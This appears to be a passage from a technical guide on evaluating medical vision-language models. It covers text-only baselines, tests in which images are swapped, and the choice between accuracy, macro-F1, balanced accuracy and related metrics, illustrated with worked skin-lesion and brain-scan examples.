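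Some models refuse to answer when the image is missing. In one of Gu and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o refused so often that it scored 3.4% without images, on questions where random guessing would give 20%. Refusing is sensible, but it makes the questions look harder to guess than they are. Evaluators should report refusals separately and use the highest text-only score from any model as the baseline for every model.

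If a model requires an image, an evaluator can supply a blank one. *PSF-Med* (2026) uses a plain white square, but the choice of substitute matters. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked models whether chest X-rays showed particular findings. Qwen3-VL-32B answered "yes" to 30.5% of the questions when given no image, but never when given random noise or a photograph of a cat in place of the X-ray.

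Training a text-only model on the benchmark gives a stricter baseline. Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 3 billion parameters on the text of 100,000 ReXVQA training questions, without the images. On held-out questions, it beat all the leading multimodal models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The comparison favours the small model, since fine-tuning on a benchmark's own questions can add tens of points, as it did on PathVQA. But the result still shows that a model can score very high on ReXVQA using only patterns in the text. Anyone who reports results for a model fine-tuned on a benchmark should also train a text-only model on the same questions.

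### Scores without images

Gu and colleagues tested six models on 743 case questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and 1,141 from *JAMA*. Each question had a short vignette and one or more images. The table shows accuracy for the five proprietary models. The sixth model, DeepSeek-VL2, scored below 40% in every condition.

| Model | NEJM, with images | NEJM, text only | JAMA, with images | JAMA, text only |
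|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9% | 67.6% | 86.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% | 65.0% | 84.8% | 74.9% |
| o3 | 80.9% | 67.0% | 84.8% | 82.7% |
| o4-mini | 75.9% | 66.5% | 80.5% | 78.4% |
| GPT-4o | 66.9% | 37.3% | 69.9% | 68.9% |

The JAMA questions are a poor test of image reading. GPT-5 leads GPT-4o by 17 points with the images and by 14 without them. A proprietary model could beat an open one on such a benchmark just by being better with text. The images matter more on NEJM, although GPT-4o's large drop without them may partly reflect refusals.

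Gu and colleagues had clinicians select 175 NEJM questions that should be impossible to answer without the image, many as bare as "What is the diagnosis?" GPT-5 scored 66.3% on these questions with images and 37.7% without, compared with 20% for random guessing. When the team shuffled the answer options, GPT-5's text-only score fell to 32.0%, a difference of only ten questions, and o4-mini's score did not change. Answer positions therefore probably explain little of GPT-5's above-chance score without images.

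The wrong options seem to have been more informative. Gu and colleagues replaced them with options from unrelated questions, and GPT-5's text-only accuracy fell step by step to 20%, the level of chance. The model may have recognized published questions from their options. It may also have picked the option that had most in common with the others, since people usually base wrong options on the right one. With images, the same replacement raised GPT-5's accuracy from 66.3% to 90.9%, because the unrelated options were easy to rule out. Plausible wrong options can therefore help a model guess without the image, even though they make the question harder when the image is provided.

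The cardiologist Topol (2026) announced in June that *Nature Medicine* had published stress tests of this kind, apparently a later version of the same work.

Asadi and colleagues ran four proprietary models on six benchmarks, three of them medical. Without images, the models kept on average 70% to 80% of the accuracy they had with images. This ratio overstates the problem because it includes lucky guesses. On MedXpertQA, which has five options, GPT-5.1 scored 43.9% without images and 65.5% with them, a ratio of 67%. Random guessing would score 20%, which would give a ratio of 31%.

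Asadi and colleagues also state that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was greater than the gain from adding images. Their own counts contradict this. Gemini-3-Pro answered 758 of the 2,000 MedXpertQA questions correctly without images (37.9%), and adding images raised its score by 39.9 points to 77.8%.

Asadi and colleagues propose cleaning a benchmark by removing every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. With three models, this left 514 of MedXpertQA's 2,000 questions. Lucky guesses could account for many of the removals: if three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions. The remaining questions are also unusual because all three models answered them incorrectly without the image. On the cleaned version of MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with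 images, below the 20% expected from random guessing among five options. Asadi and colleagues warn that such scores can only be used to rank the models that took part in the cleaning.

D'Cunha and colleagues ran five open-weight models on MMBU with and without images. On questions with answer options, the average F1 was 0.351 with images and 0.182 without, almost the same as the 0.180 expected from random guessing. The average without images is limited evidence that the questions require them, because it combines quite different scores, including 0.226 for InternVL3.5-8B and 0.110 for MedGemma-4B. Random guessing would not produce a score as low as 0.110, so MedGemma-4B probably often failed to give a valid option, which MMBU's scoring counts as wrong. The test also included no proprietary models, which may be better at guessing.

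### Balancing the answers

Abbasi, Nerrise and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroQA*, tried to remove such clues while building their benchmark, which has 56,953 questions about three-dimensional brain MRI scans. They made four changes:

- They dropped templates in which more than 95% of the questions had the same answer, and thinned out those where the share was 70% to 95%.
- They equalized the number of "yes" and "no" answers for each template within each source dataset.
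- They spread the correct options evenly over the four positions.
- They deleted the names of the source datasets from the questions, since a name can reveal which disease the patients were likely to have.

Text-only accuracy on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions fell from more than 80% to 44.6%, where chance is 39.5%. For comparison, Abbasi and colleagues calculated floors for six public benchmarks by taking the higher of Gemini-2.5-Pro's text-only score and the constant-answer score for each template.

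| Benchmark | Chance | Floor | Floor minus chance | As a share of the distance from chance to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathVQA, yes-or-no questions | 50.0% | 63.3% | 13.3 points | 27% |
| 3D-RAD (chest CT) | 45.1% | 68.6% | 23.5 points | 43% |
| MedBookVQA (textbooks) | 25.0% | 49.2% | 24.2 points | 32% |
| MedXpertQA, multimodal part | 20.0% | 46.7% | 26.7 points | 33% |
| M3D-VQA (mixed 3D scans) | 25.0% | 52.0% | 27.0 points | 36% |
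| MMMU, health and medicine | 26.0% | 55.1% | 29.1 points | 39% |
| NeuroQA | 39.5% | 44.6% | 5.1 points | 8% |

The last column adjusts for the different numbers of options. By that measure, 3D-RAD's answers are the easiest to guess, and NeuroQA's are still by far the hardest.

On NeuroQA's public test split, however, the floor is 49.4%. For yes-or-no questions alone it is 57.4%, even though Abbasi and colleagues balanced the full set exactly. The small number of test questions per template could explain this. If a template has 25 yes-or-no questions in the test split, drawn at random from a balanced pool, the more common answer will make up 58% of them on average. Choosing the most common answers from the test questions therefore sets the floor too high. It is better to choose them on the training split and score them on the test split.

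This affects NeuroQA's main result, that no vision-language model exceeded the floor. The best model, Gemini-3.1-Pro, scored 47.5%, and GPT-5.2 scored 46.3%. If constant answers scored 50% on the yes-or-no questions, the overall floor would be about 45%, and both models would be slightly above it.

Abbasi and colleagues also gave 100 test questions to two clinicians, a radiology resident and a neurosurgery resident, who could scroll through the scans. On the 90 yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, the clinicians averaged 48.9%, slightly below the 49.4% that constant answers score on the whole test split. The clinicians' sample had a larger share of yes-or-no questions, and constant answers would score about 54% on that mix. Ninety questions are too few to give much weight to a gap of a few points, but the clinicians clearly had no large advantage over constant answers.

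One reason is that many of the correct answers come from clinical tests or from software that measures brain structures, and nobody can read those off a scan by eye. Yet the clinicians averaged only 50.0% even on the kinds of question that Abbasi and colleagues consider answerable by eye. A neural network trained on 40,355 of the benchmark's questions and their scans did no better, scoring 43.7% on the yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. To show that a benchmark is useful, its builders therefore have to show that somebody can answer the questions with the images, as well as that models score poorly without them.

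### Testing whether a model uses the image

A high text-only score shows that a question is weak, but the model may still use the image when it has one. A doctor who can guess the diagnosis from the patient's history will still look at the X-ray, and may change her mind. To find out whether a model uses the image, an evaluator has to keep the question fixed and change the image.

Lotfinia and colleagues did this with eight open-weight models and 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. For the questions about whether a finding was present, they replaced the X-ray with one from another patient, for which the correct answer was either the same or the opposite. They then counted how many of each model's originally correct answers changed under each type of replacement.

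| Model | Accuracy on all questions | Answers changed, same correct answer | Answers changed, opposite correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8% | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0% | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2% | 23.9% | 53.5% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6% | 13.6% | 15.0% |

The two replacements must be compared because any new X-ray might change an answer for irrelevant reasons, such as a different body shape or machine. MedGemma-1.5 changed its answer in 53.5% of the cases where it should have and 23.9% of the cases where it should not have, a difference of 29.6 points. The difference is zero for a model that ignores the image, however well it guesses. LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to every question, so its difference was zero. Mistral changed some answers, but about equally often in both cases, so it was reacting to the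 image without detecting the finding.

Removing the image is not enough to tell whether a model uses it. Qwen3-VL still gave 64.3% of its originally correct answers with no image. But swapping the X-ray for one with the opposite answer changed its replies almost twice as often as swapping it for one with the same answer, which shows that the model does use the X-ray.

Accuracy alone would not have revealed these differences. A text-only version of MedGemma scored 55.3% on the full set, more than LLaVA-Med or Mistral scored with the X-rays. On the 452 questions where the finding was present, it scored 91.8% and beat Gemma-4 by 4.5 points, but answering "yes" every time would have scored 100%.

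*PSF-Med* also swaps X-rays between patients, but it only measures whether the answer changes. That is harder to interpret, because the answer should stay "no" if neither patient has an effusion.

Gu and colleagues replaced the images in 40 NEJM questions with images that made one of the wrong options correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, which they interpreted as a sign of brittle associations between images and answers. But they apparently scored the altered questions against the new correct answers. A model that ignored the image would have kept giving the old answers and scored close to zero, so 51.7% means GPT-5 chose the answer that matched the new image about half the time. The new images may also have been harder to read.

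Evaluators can also choose images for which the usual answer is wrong. In *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (2025), models answered questions about 100 images of typical anatomy and 100 of atypical anatomy. When the prompt told them to expect atypical anatomy, the difference in accuracy between the two groups reversed, so their answers depended heavily on the expectations set by the text. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026) reports a similar reliance on text. Replacing the image lowered MedGemma's accuracy only from 0.76 to 0.72, while text that conflicted with the image cut every model's accuracy to between 0.17 and 0.34.

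A model's explanation cannot replace these tests. Asadi and colleagues asked leading models 200 questions about images without supplying the images, and on average the models confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time. Gemini-3-Pro, for example, diagnosed a large stroke on an MRI scan that did not exist. A software fault that drops images from an evaluation may therefore go unnoticed, so evaluators should check that each image reached the model.

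In Lotfinia and colleagues' study, even the models that used the X-rays kept about half of their initially correct answers when swapping the X-rays should have changed them. Wrong labels may explain some of this, since the labels came from radiology reports, but they are unlikely to explain most of it, because two radiologists who read a balanced set of 200 cases scored 86.0% and 82.0%, while the systems scored between 50.0% and 73.0%.

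## Choosing between accuracy and macro-F1 when some diagnoses are rare

A model that always gives the same answer can score well when one diagnosis is much more common than the others, even if every question in the test needs the image. *A critical analysis of metrics used for measuring progress in artificial intelligence* (2020) calls this the "accuracy paradox". Medical test sets are often imbalanced in this way, so the choice of metric can determine which model ranks higher.

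### An example with 1,000 skin lesions

Suppose a test has 1,000 photographs of skin lesions: 900 nevi (ordinary moles), 70 basal cell carcinomas (a common skin cancer that rarely spreads) and 30 melanomas (a rarer and more dangerous cancer). Model A calls every lesion a nevus. Model B tries to tell them apart, with these results:

| True diagnosis | B answers nevus | B answers carcinoma | B answers melanoma | Total |
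|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nevus | 810 | 60 | 30 | 900 |
| Carcinoma | 14 | 49 | 7 | 70 |
| Melanoma | 6 | 3 | 21 | 30 |
| Total | 830 | 112 | 58 | 1,000 |

Model A gets 900 cases right and Model B gets 880, so Model A has the higher accuracy (0.90 versus 0.88) even though it finds no cancer.

This happens because accuracy counts every mistake equally. All 100 of A's mistakes are cancers that it labels as moles. B makes 120 mistakes, but only 20 of them are cancers labeled as moles. Another 90 are moles labeled as cancer, and 10 are cancers labeled as the wrong type. Suppose one missed cancer is as bad as *c* false alarms, and naming the wrong type of cancer is as bad as one false alarm. A's mistakes are then as bad as 100*c* false alarms and B's are as bad as 20*c* + 100, so B is better whenever *c* is above 1.25. Few doctors would set *c* lower than that, since a false alarm usually leads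 to a biopsy and a missed melanoma can kill.

### The formulas

All the common scores come from each class's true positives (TP), false positives (FP), false negatives (FN) and true negatives (TN). With N cases and K classes:

- Plain accuracy = correct answers / N
- Label-wise accuracy = the average over the K classes of (TP + TN) / N
- Balanced accuracy = the average over the K classes of recall, TP / (TP + FN)
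- F1 for one class = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)
- Macro-F1 = the average of the K class F1 scores, each with the same weight
- Weighted F1 = the average of the K class F1 scores, each weighted by the class's share of the cases
- Micro-F1 = 2ΣTP / (2ΣTP + ΣFP + ΣFN), where Σ adds up the counts from all the classes

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is closer to the lower of the two than an ordinary average would be. Grandini, Bagli and Visani (2020), in *Metrics for Multi-Class Classification*, give the example of a model with 60% precision and 100% recall. The ordinary average is 80%, but F1 is 75%.

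Model B finds 21 of the 30 melanomas and misses 9. It also calls 30 nevi and 7 carcinomas melanoma, so it has 37 false positives. Its F1 for melanoma is 42 / (42 + 37 + 9), or 0.477. The other classes work the same way:

| | Nevus | Carcinoma | Melanoma | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model B, recall | 0.900 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.767 |
| Model B, precision | 0.976 | 0.438 | 0.362 | 0.592 |
| Model B, F1 | 0.936 | 0.538 | 0.477 | 0.651 |
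| Model A, recall | 1.000 | 0 | 0 | 0.333 |
| Model A, F1 | 0.947 | 0 | 0 | 0.316 |

Model A never predicts "melanoma", so its precision for melanoma would be zero divided by zero. Its F1 is still defined because the formula's denominator includes the 30 missed melanomas.

Here are all the overall scores for the two models:

| Score | Model A | Model B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain accuracy | 0.900 | 0.880 | A |
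| Micro-F1 | 0.900 | 0.880 | A |
| Label-wise accuracy | 0.933 | 0.920 | A |
| Weighted F1 | 0.853 | 0.895 | B |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.333 | 0.767 | B |
| Macro-F1 | 0.316 | 0.651 | B |

Weighted F1 happens to be higher for B here, but nevi still carry 90% of the weight. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, proves that an additional mistake can raise weighted F1, and finds no clear reason to use it instead of accuracy.

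Some papers use the name macro-F1 for a different formula, which combines average precision with average recall. Grandini and colleagues use this formula, which would give Model B a score of 0.668. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, recommend averaging the class F1 scores, as in the list above.

### Why micro-F1 is usually just accuracy

Micro-F1 equals plain accuracy whenever each case has one true label and gets one answer. If Model B calls a nevus a melanoma, that mistake is a false positive for melanoma and a false negative for nevus. Every wrong answer therefore adds one to ΣFP and one to ΣFN. If C of the N answers are correct, both sums equal N − C, and

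micro-F1 = 2C / (2C + 2(N − C)) = C / N.

Model B has 880 correct answers, 120 false positives and 120 false negatives, so its micro-F1 is 1,760 / 2,000 = 0.88. Micro-F1 always equals accuracy on such a test, so reporting both adds no information.

The identity also helps to check published tables quickly. In *NeuroVLM-Bench*, Trojachanec Dineva, Andonov and colleagues (2026) tested how well 20 models sorted brain scans into tumour, stroke, multiple sclerosis, other abnormalities or normal. In the final round, nine models each received four example images per class. MedGemma 1.5 4B answered every case in a valid format, so its micro-F1 and accuracy should be identical, but the table gives a micro-F1 of 0.725 and an "accuracy" of 0.591.

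The column probably contains balanced accuracy, the only kind of accuracy in the paper's list of classification metrics. Trojachanec Dineva and colleagues write that GPT-5 Chat had the highest overall accuracy in this round, at 0.725, but this figure is probably its balanced accuracy. By micro-F1, the better guide to the share of correct answers, the model scored 0.712 and came sixth out of nine.

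The identity does not hold in two situations. The first is when a case can have several labels. A model that names only one of an X-ray's two findings has one true positive, one false negative and no false positives, so its F1 on that X-ray is 2/3, compared with zero under an exact-match rule.

Micro-F1 also differs from accuracy when a model leaves cases unanswered and the scorer counts each one as a false negative but not as a false positive, as Trojachanec Dineva and colleagues do. If *a* is the share of all cases the model gets right and *r* is the share it leaves unanswered, micro-F1 becomes 2*a* / (2 − *r*). A model that answers half the cases, all correctly, has an accuracy of 0.50 but a micro-F1 of 0.67. Comparing such scores therefore requires knowing how often each model left cases unanswered.

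### Why label-wise accuracy flatters

Label-wise accuracy breaks each case into K yes-or-no decisions, one for each diagnosis. For one skin lesion, the scorer checks the model's answers for nevus, carcinoma and melanoma separately. When Model A labels a melanoma as a nevus, it is wrong about nevus and melanoma but still gets credit for not labeling the lesion a carcinoma.

The size of this bonus is easy to calculate. N cases with K classes make NK decisions. Each wrong answer makes exactly two of those decisions wrong, one for the class that the model named and one for the true class. If *a* is the plain accuracy, there are (1 − *a*)N wrong answers and 2(1 − *a*)N wrong decisions, so

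label-wise accuracy = 1 − 2(1 − *a*) / K.

For Model A this gives 1 − 2 × 0.10 / 3, or 0.933, as in the table. For a given error rate, label-wise accuracy rises with the number of classes. On a test with five equally common classes, a model that always gives the same answer is right 20% of the time. Its label-wise accuracy is 1 − 2 × 0.8 / 5 = 0.68, but its macro-F1 is only 0.067.

A model that gets every one of the five-class cases wrong still scores 0.60, because only two of its five decisions per case are wrong. Giving no answer raises the score to 0.80, because then only one decision per case is wrong. On a test with 136 skin conditions, like Google's but without the short list of options, a model that was always wrong would score 0.985.

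On any one test where every model answers every case, label-wise accuracy ranks the models in the same order as plain accuracy. It only makes the scores look higher and the gaps smaller. With five classes, a 10-point gap in plain accuracy becomes a gap of 4 points. The real danger is a comparison between papers, where a label-wise score of 0.80 may stand next to a plain accuracy of 0.60 from somewhere else. The reader can convert one into the other by turning the formula round:

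*a* = 1 − K(1 − label-wise accuracy) / 2.

With five classes, a label-wise accuracy of 0.80 corresponds to a plain accuracy of 0.50, so a model with that score is weaker than one with a plain accuracy above 0.50.

Label-wise accuracy makes more sense for X-rays that can show several findings, because the model makes a separate decision about each one. Scores still come out high, since most findings are absent from most X-rays. If a test covers 14 findings and each appears in 10% of the images, a model that answers "no" to everything has a label-wise accuracy of 0.90 but a macro-F1 of zero over the 14 findings.

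Merging classes can also hide mistakes. *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) gives the example of a classifier that can tell triangles from circles but confuses two kinds of circle. Its accuracy is good when the circles are merged into one class, but it scores poorly when each kind counts separately. Similarly, a model that separated moles from cancers but confused carcinoma with melanoma would score well on a "benign or malignant" test.

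### The case for macro-F1

Macro-F1 gives a rare disease as much weight as a common one. In the skin example, melanoma makes up 3% of the cases but a third of the score. Trojachanec Dineva and colleagues chose macro-F1 as their main ranking score for this reason. Only 257 of their 29,538 images belong to "other abnormalities", a class that includes abscesses and cysts that can look like tumours. Mistaking an abscess for a tumour can lead to surgery for a patient who needs antibiotics, but a model could misclassify all 257 images and lose less than one percentage point of accuracy.

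Whether an open or a proprietary model wins also depends on the score used. The table compares the open-weight MedGemma 1.5 4B with the proprietary GPT-5 Chat in the final round.

| Class | Images in the whole collection | MedGemma 1.5 4B, F1 | GPT-5 Chat, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour | 12,149 | 0.870 | 0.876 |
| Normal | 9,158 | 0.687 | 0.527 |
| Stroke | 6,563 | 0.568 | 0.758 |
| Multiple sclerosis | 1,411 | 0.532 | 0.525 |
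| Other abnormalities | 257 | 0.130 | 0.216 |
| Micro-F1 | | 0.725 | 0.712 |
| Macro-F1 | | 0.557 | 0.580 |

MedGemma scores higher on micro-F1, largely because it is better at recognizing normal scans, which are common. GPT-5 Chat scores higher on macro-F1 because it is better at recognizing both stroke and other abnormalities. About three quarters of its lead comes from other abnormalities, which had only about 64 images in the final test, so the lead is not very secure. For a hospital that mainly wants to catch strokes, the stroke row is more useful than either overall score.

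Balanced accuracy also gives every class the same weight, and it is easier to interpret than macro-F1. Opitz describes it as the probability of a correct answer for a random case from a randomly chosen class. It is also the accuracy the model would have if all classes were equally common. The argument for macro-F1 is that it penalizes false alarms more directly.

Suppose the skin clinic sees ten times as many moles, 9,000 instead of 900, and Model B makes the same kinds of mistake at the same rates. It now flags 980 lesions as cancer, and 900 of them are moles. In the original test it flagged 170, of which 90 were moles. Its balanced accuracy is still 0.767, because recall for each class has not changed. Its macro-F1 falls from 0.651 to 0.400, because precision for both cancers has collapsed. (The same sensitivity makes it hard to compare macro-F1 scores from test sets with different mixes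 of patients.)

*Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the same problem with an example in which accuracy and balanced accuracy stay high despite many false positives. Only a score that takes precision into account reveals them. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a companion guide to choosing metrics, recommends considering balanced accuracy when classes are very unequal in size but equally important, or when test sets differ in how common each disease is. It advises against balanced accuracy when the user needs to know how far to trust a positive answer. Users in a clinic usually need to know this, because any positive answer may lead to a biopsy or another scan.

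Guessing also scores low on both metrics. Opitz shows that random guessing has an expected balanced accuracy of 1/K and an expected macro-F1 of at most 1/K, however common the largest class is. Always giving the same answer yields a macro-F1 of 2*p* / (K(1 + *p*)), where *p* is the share of cases for which that answer is correct. With three classes and *p* = 0.9, this is Model A's 0.316. Guessing each skin diagnosis with equal probability would score even lower, about 0.22. So a macro-F1 of 0.35 on the skin test, unlike an accuracy of 0.90, would at least be higher than guessing scores on average.

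Another reason to use macro-F1 is that researchers can calculate it from the diagnoses a vision-language model writes. They often score older classifiers by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), the probability that a model ranks a random case with the disease above a random case without it. Calculating AUC requires a number for each case, such as a probability, and a vision-language model normally writes only a diagnosis.

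AUC can mislead even when a model does supply a confidence score. Trojachanec Dineva and colleagues prompted 20 models to give one with each diagnosis. In the first round, Llama 3.2 11B had the highest AUC, 0.949, but its macro-F1 was 0.039 and it declined to diagnose 86% of the images.

Macro-F1 is popular partly out of habit. Opitz found that it was the most common metric in 42 language-processing classification competitions from a five-year period. Only 10.9% of the papers gave a sensible argument for their choice of metric, and only 23.8% gave a formula. Some said only that their classes were imbalanced, which is equally true of many tests where balanced accuracy would be the better choice. Reinke and colleagues similarly found that 24% of 138 medical image-analysis competitions from 2018 to 2022 had chosen metrics because they were common practice.

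The choice of metric can change which system ranks first. In a 2017 competition to classify tweets as positive, negative or neutral, the organizers ranked 37 systems by balanced accuracy, and two tied for first place with 68.1%. Opitz notes that the fifth-place system had the highest plain accuracy of the top eight, 66.4%. On macro-F1, it tied with one of the winners at 66.0%.

### When accuracy is enough

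The case for plain accuracy is clearest in multiple-choice exams, where the share of questions answered correctly is the only meaningful score that can be calculated from the answer letters. In MedXpertQA, option B may be a disease in one question and a drug in the next. An F1 score for "B" would combine answers that share only a letter, and weighting the letters equally, as macro-F1 does, would not give rare diseases more weight.

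In MMBU, D'Cunha and colleagues report micro-F1 in the main table and accuracy in a later comparison that gives the models more context. For questions with a single correct option, both measure essentially the share of correct answers. Claude Opus 5 has the best main-table score for classifying whole images with answer options, 0.478, which means it got about 48% of those questions right. In the later comparison, the overall score is the average of eight task accuracies, so a small task counts as much as a large one, just as a rare diagnosis counts as much as a common one in macro-F1.

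Some multiple-choice tests are really classification tests. If every question offers the same five grades of diabetic eye disease, each option stands for a diagnosis. A model can then get high accuracy by always choosing the most common grade, so macro-F1 is appropriate. If the options appear in a different order each time, the evaluator has to convert the answer letters back into diagnoses before calculating macro-F1.

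Accuracy also works well when the classes are about the same size. If they are exactly equal, accuracy is identical to balanced accuracy, and macro-F1 is usually close to both. This is one advantage of a balanced test, but the evaluator then has to estimate separately how many false alarms the model would produce at the disease rates seen in a clinic.

Accuracy is the right score when every case matters equally and the test has the same mix of cases as the intended use. Grandini and colleagues suggest asking whether the goal is to put as many individual cases as possible in the right class. In one of their examples, a classifier sorts 1,550 cases into four classes with an accuracy of 0.689 and a balanced accuracy of 0.615. The difference is mainly due to the smallest class, where it gets only 5 of 62 cases right. A hospital using such a classifier to sort old scans by body part could reasonably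 go by the accuracy, since it would have to refile about 31% of the scans whichever body parts they showed. But if the smallest class were melanoma, getting only 5 of 62 cases right would rule the classifier out.

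## Where macro-F1 misleads and what to report beside it

Macro-F1 ranks Model B, which finds most of the cancers, above Model A, which finds none. But it also has faults, some large enough to change which model ranks higher.

### Two formulas with one name

Model B's macro-F1 is 0.651 if we average the class F1 scores, and 0.668 if we take the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall. *Sample Efficient Model Evaluation* (2021), for example, uses the second formula.

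In *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, Opitz and Burst prove that the second formula never gives a lower score than the first and can give one up to 0.5 higher. One of their examples, recast here in medical terms, comes close to that limit. Suppose a test has 100 melanomas and 10,100 moles, and a model labels everything melanoma except 100 of the moles. It gets 200 of 10,200 cases right, or 2%. F1 is 0.02 for both classes, so the first formula gives 0.02. The second gives 0.505 because it averages precision and recall separately across the classes, and melanoma's perfect recall and the moles' perfect precision raise both averages even though neither class has both.

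The choice of formula can also reverse a ranking. In another of their examples, making a classifier more biased towards one class lowers its score from 0.49 to 0.48 by the first formula but raises it from 0.50 to 0.55 by the second. Opitz quotes a team in a 2023 language-processing competition that trained and validated its system without knowing that the organizers used the second formula.

### The mix of patients

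The table shows Model B's scores on three mixes of patients. Its error rates for each diagnosis are the same throughout.

| Nevi / carcinomas / melanomas | Plain accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Precision for melanoma | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 / 300 / 300 | 0.767 | 0.767 | 0.840 | 0.765 |
| 900 / 70 / 30 | 0.880 | 0.767 | 0.362 | 0.651 |
| 9,000 / 70 / 30 | 0.898 | 0.767 | 0.064 | 0.400 |

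If one paper reports a macro-F1 of 0.77 and another reports 0.40, the two models may be equally good. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives a single-disease example in which sensitivity stays at 80% and specificity at 90%. When prevalence falls from 50% to 0.1%, F1 falls from 0.842 to 0.016.

A reader who has the full confusion matrix (the table of true diagnoses against the model's answers) can correct for this by scaling each true diagnosis's row to match the number of patients with that diagnosis in their own clinic, then recalculating the scores. Opitz calls this "prevalence calibration" when the new row totals are all equal, as in the first row above. The correction assumes that the model's error rates for each diagnosis would be the same in the clinic, but they may differ if the clinic sees melanomas at an earlier stage.

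Low prevalence also weakens the main argument for macro-F1, that it protects rare diseases. *Rare Disease Classification in Video Capsule Endoscopy* (2026), which studies images from a swallowed camera, derives the decision rule that maximizes macro-F1. This rule normally favours rare classes, but it stops doing so below a certain prevalence, because precision shrinks in proportion to prevalence. In the example from Baygin and colleagues, a model that catches 80% of the cases of a disease with 0.1% prevalence has an F1 of 0.016 for that disease, which adds only about 0.005 to a three-class average. A developer who tunes a model for macro-F1 therefore gains almost nothing by making it better at finding this disease, and may lose more through false alarms.

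### Very small and empty classes

If four cases of Merkel cell carcinoma, a very rare skin cancer, were added to the 1,000 lesions, a model that recognized one of them with no false alarms would have an F1 of 0.40 for this class. If it recognized three, again with no false alarms, its F1 would be 0.86. Recognizing those two additional cases would raise the four-class macro-F1 by more than 11 points. The F1 for nevi would have to drop from 0.94 to 0.48 to change macro-F1 by the same amount.

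*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) mentions early recommendations of at least 100 to 200 cases in the smaller of two outcome groups. Many rare classes in medical benchmarks have fewer. An evaluator can still report a class with four cases, but should give the count ("3 of 4") and show the average without that class.

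A class with no cases creates a different problem. If the list of allowed answers includes Merkel cell carcinoma, but the test has no such cases and the model never gives that answer, F1 for the class is zero divided by zero. Evaluators can set it to 0, set it to 1 or leave the class out, which gives Model B a macro-F1 of 0.488, 0.738 or 0.651 respectively. *Macro F1 and Macro F1* uses zero, while Baygin and colleagues' code leaves such values undefined. A class that has cases but that the model never gives as an answer is less troublesome because its F1 is zero, as for Model A's melanomas.

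Vision-language models can also answer with a diagnosis that isn't on the list. By default, the Python library scikit-learn averages F1 over every label that occurs in the correct answers or the model's answers. If Model B calls a single mole "lentigo", the library adds a fourth class with an F1 of zero, and macro-F1 drops from 0.65 to about 0.49. To prevent this, the evaluator should fix the list of classes before the test and count any other answer as a miss for the true class.

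### Which mistakes the model makes

Baygin and colleagues give an example with 90 true positives, 10 false negatives and 10 false positives. F1 is 0.90 whether there are no true negatives or 10,000, even though the model raises a false alarm for every healthy patient in the first case and for about one in a thousand in the second.

This fault matters less for macro-F1 when the classes are mutually exclusive and healthy patients have their own class, since a true negative for the disease is then a true positive for "healthy". Averaging the two classes' F1 scores gives 0.45 in the first case and 0.95 in the second. But in a chest X-ray test with 14 possible findings, macro-F1 usually averages only the F1 scores for the presence of each finding, so true negatives don't count.

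A more serious fault is that macro-F1 ignores what a model mistakes a disease for. Compare Model B with a hypothetical Model C that makes slightly different mistakes:

| True diagnosis | Wrong answer | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | Nevus | 6 | 9 |
| Melanoma | Carcinoma | 3 | 0 |
| Carcinoma | Nevus | 14 | 11 |
| Carcinoma | Melanoma | 7 | 10 |
| Nevus | Carcinoma | 60 | 63 |
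| Nevus | Melanoma | 30 | 27 |

Models B and C make the same number of predictions for each class and get the same number right, so their precision, recall, F1, macro-F1 and accuracy are identical. But Model C classifies nine melanoma cases as harmless moles, and Model B classifies six that way.

*Metrics reloaded* recommends expected cost when some confusions are worse than others. The evaluator gives each kind of mistake a cost and averages the costs over all cases. Suppose calling a melanoma a nevus costs 50, calling a carcinoma a nevus costs 10 and any other mistake costs 1. Model B's expected cost is then 0.54 per patient, Model C's is 0.66 and Model A's is 2.20. These costs are invented, and doctors would argue about the real ones. Reporting accuracy instead still involves a choice of costs, because accuracy in effect sets every cost to 1.

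### Averages of averages

Large benchmarks often average macro-F1 over datasets and then over medical specialties. Suppose a benchmark has five chest X-ray datasets with 14 findings each, including collapsed lung, and one skin dataset with three diagnoses, including melanoma. If the two specialties count equally, melanoma makes up 1/6 of the final score, and collapsed lung in any one chest dataset makes up 1/140. Melanoma therefore counts about 23 times as much, only because the skin specialty has fewer datasets and fewer diagnoses.

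These weights can decide which model wins. Suppose one model scores 0.80 on each of the five chest datasets and 0.50 on the skin dataset, while another scores 0.70 and 0.65. The first wins by 0.75 to 0.69 if all six datasets count equally, but the second wins by 0.675 to 0.65 if the two specialties count equally. Neither set of weights reflects how many patients have each disease or how much harm a mistake does. Reporting results for each dataset lets readers apply weights that suit their own work.

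### Other scores that need only the answers

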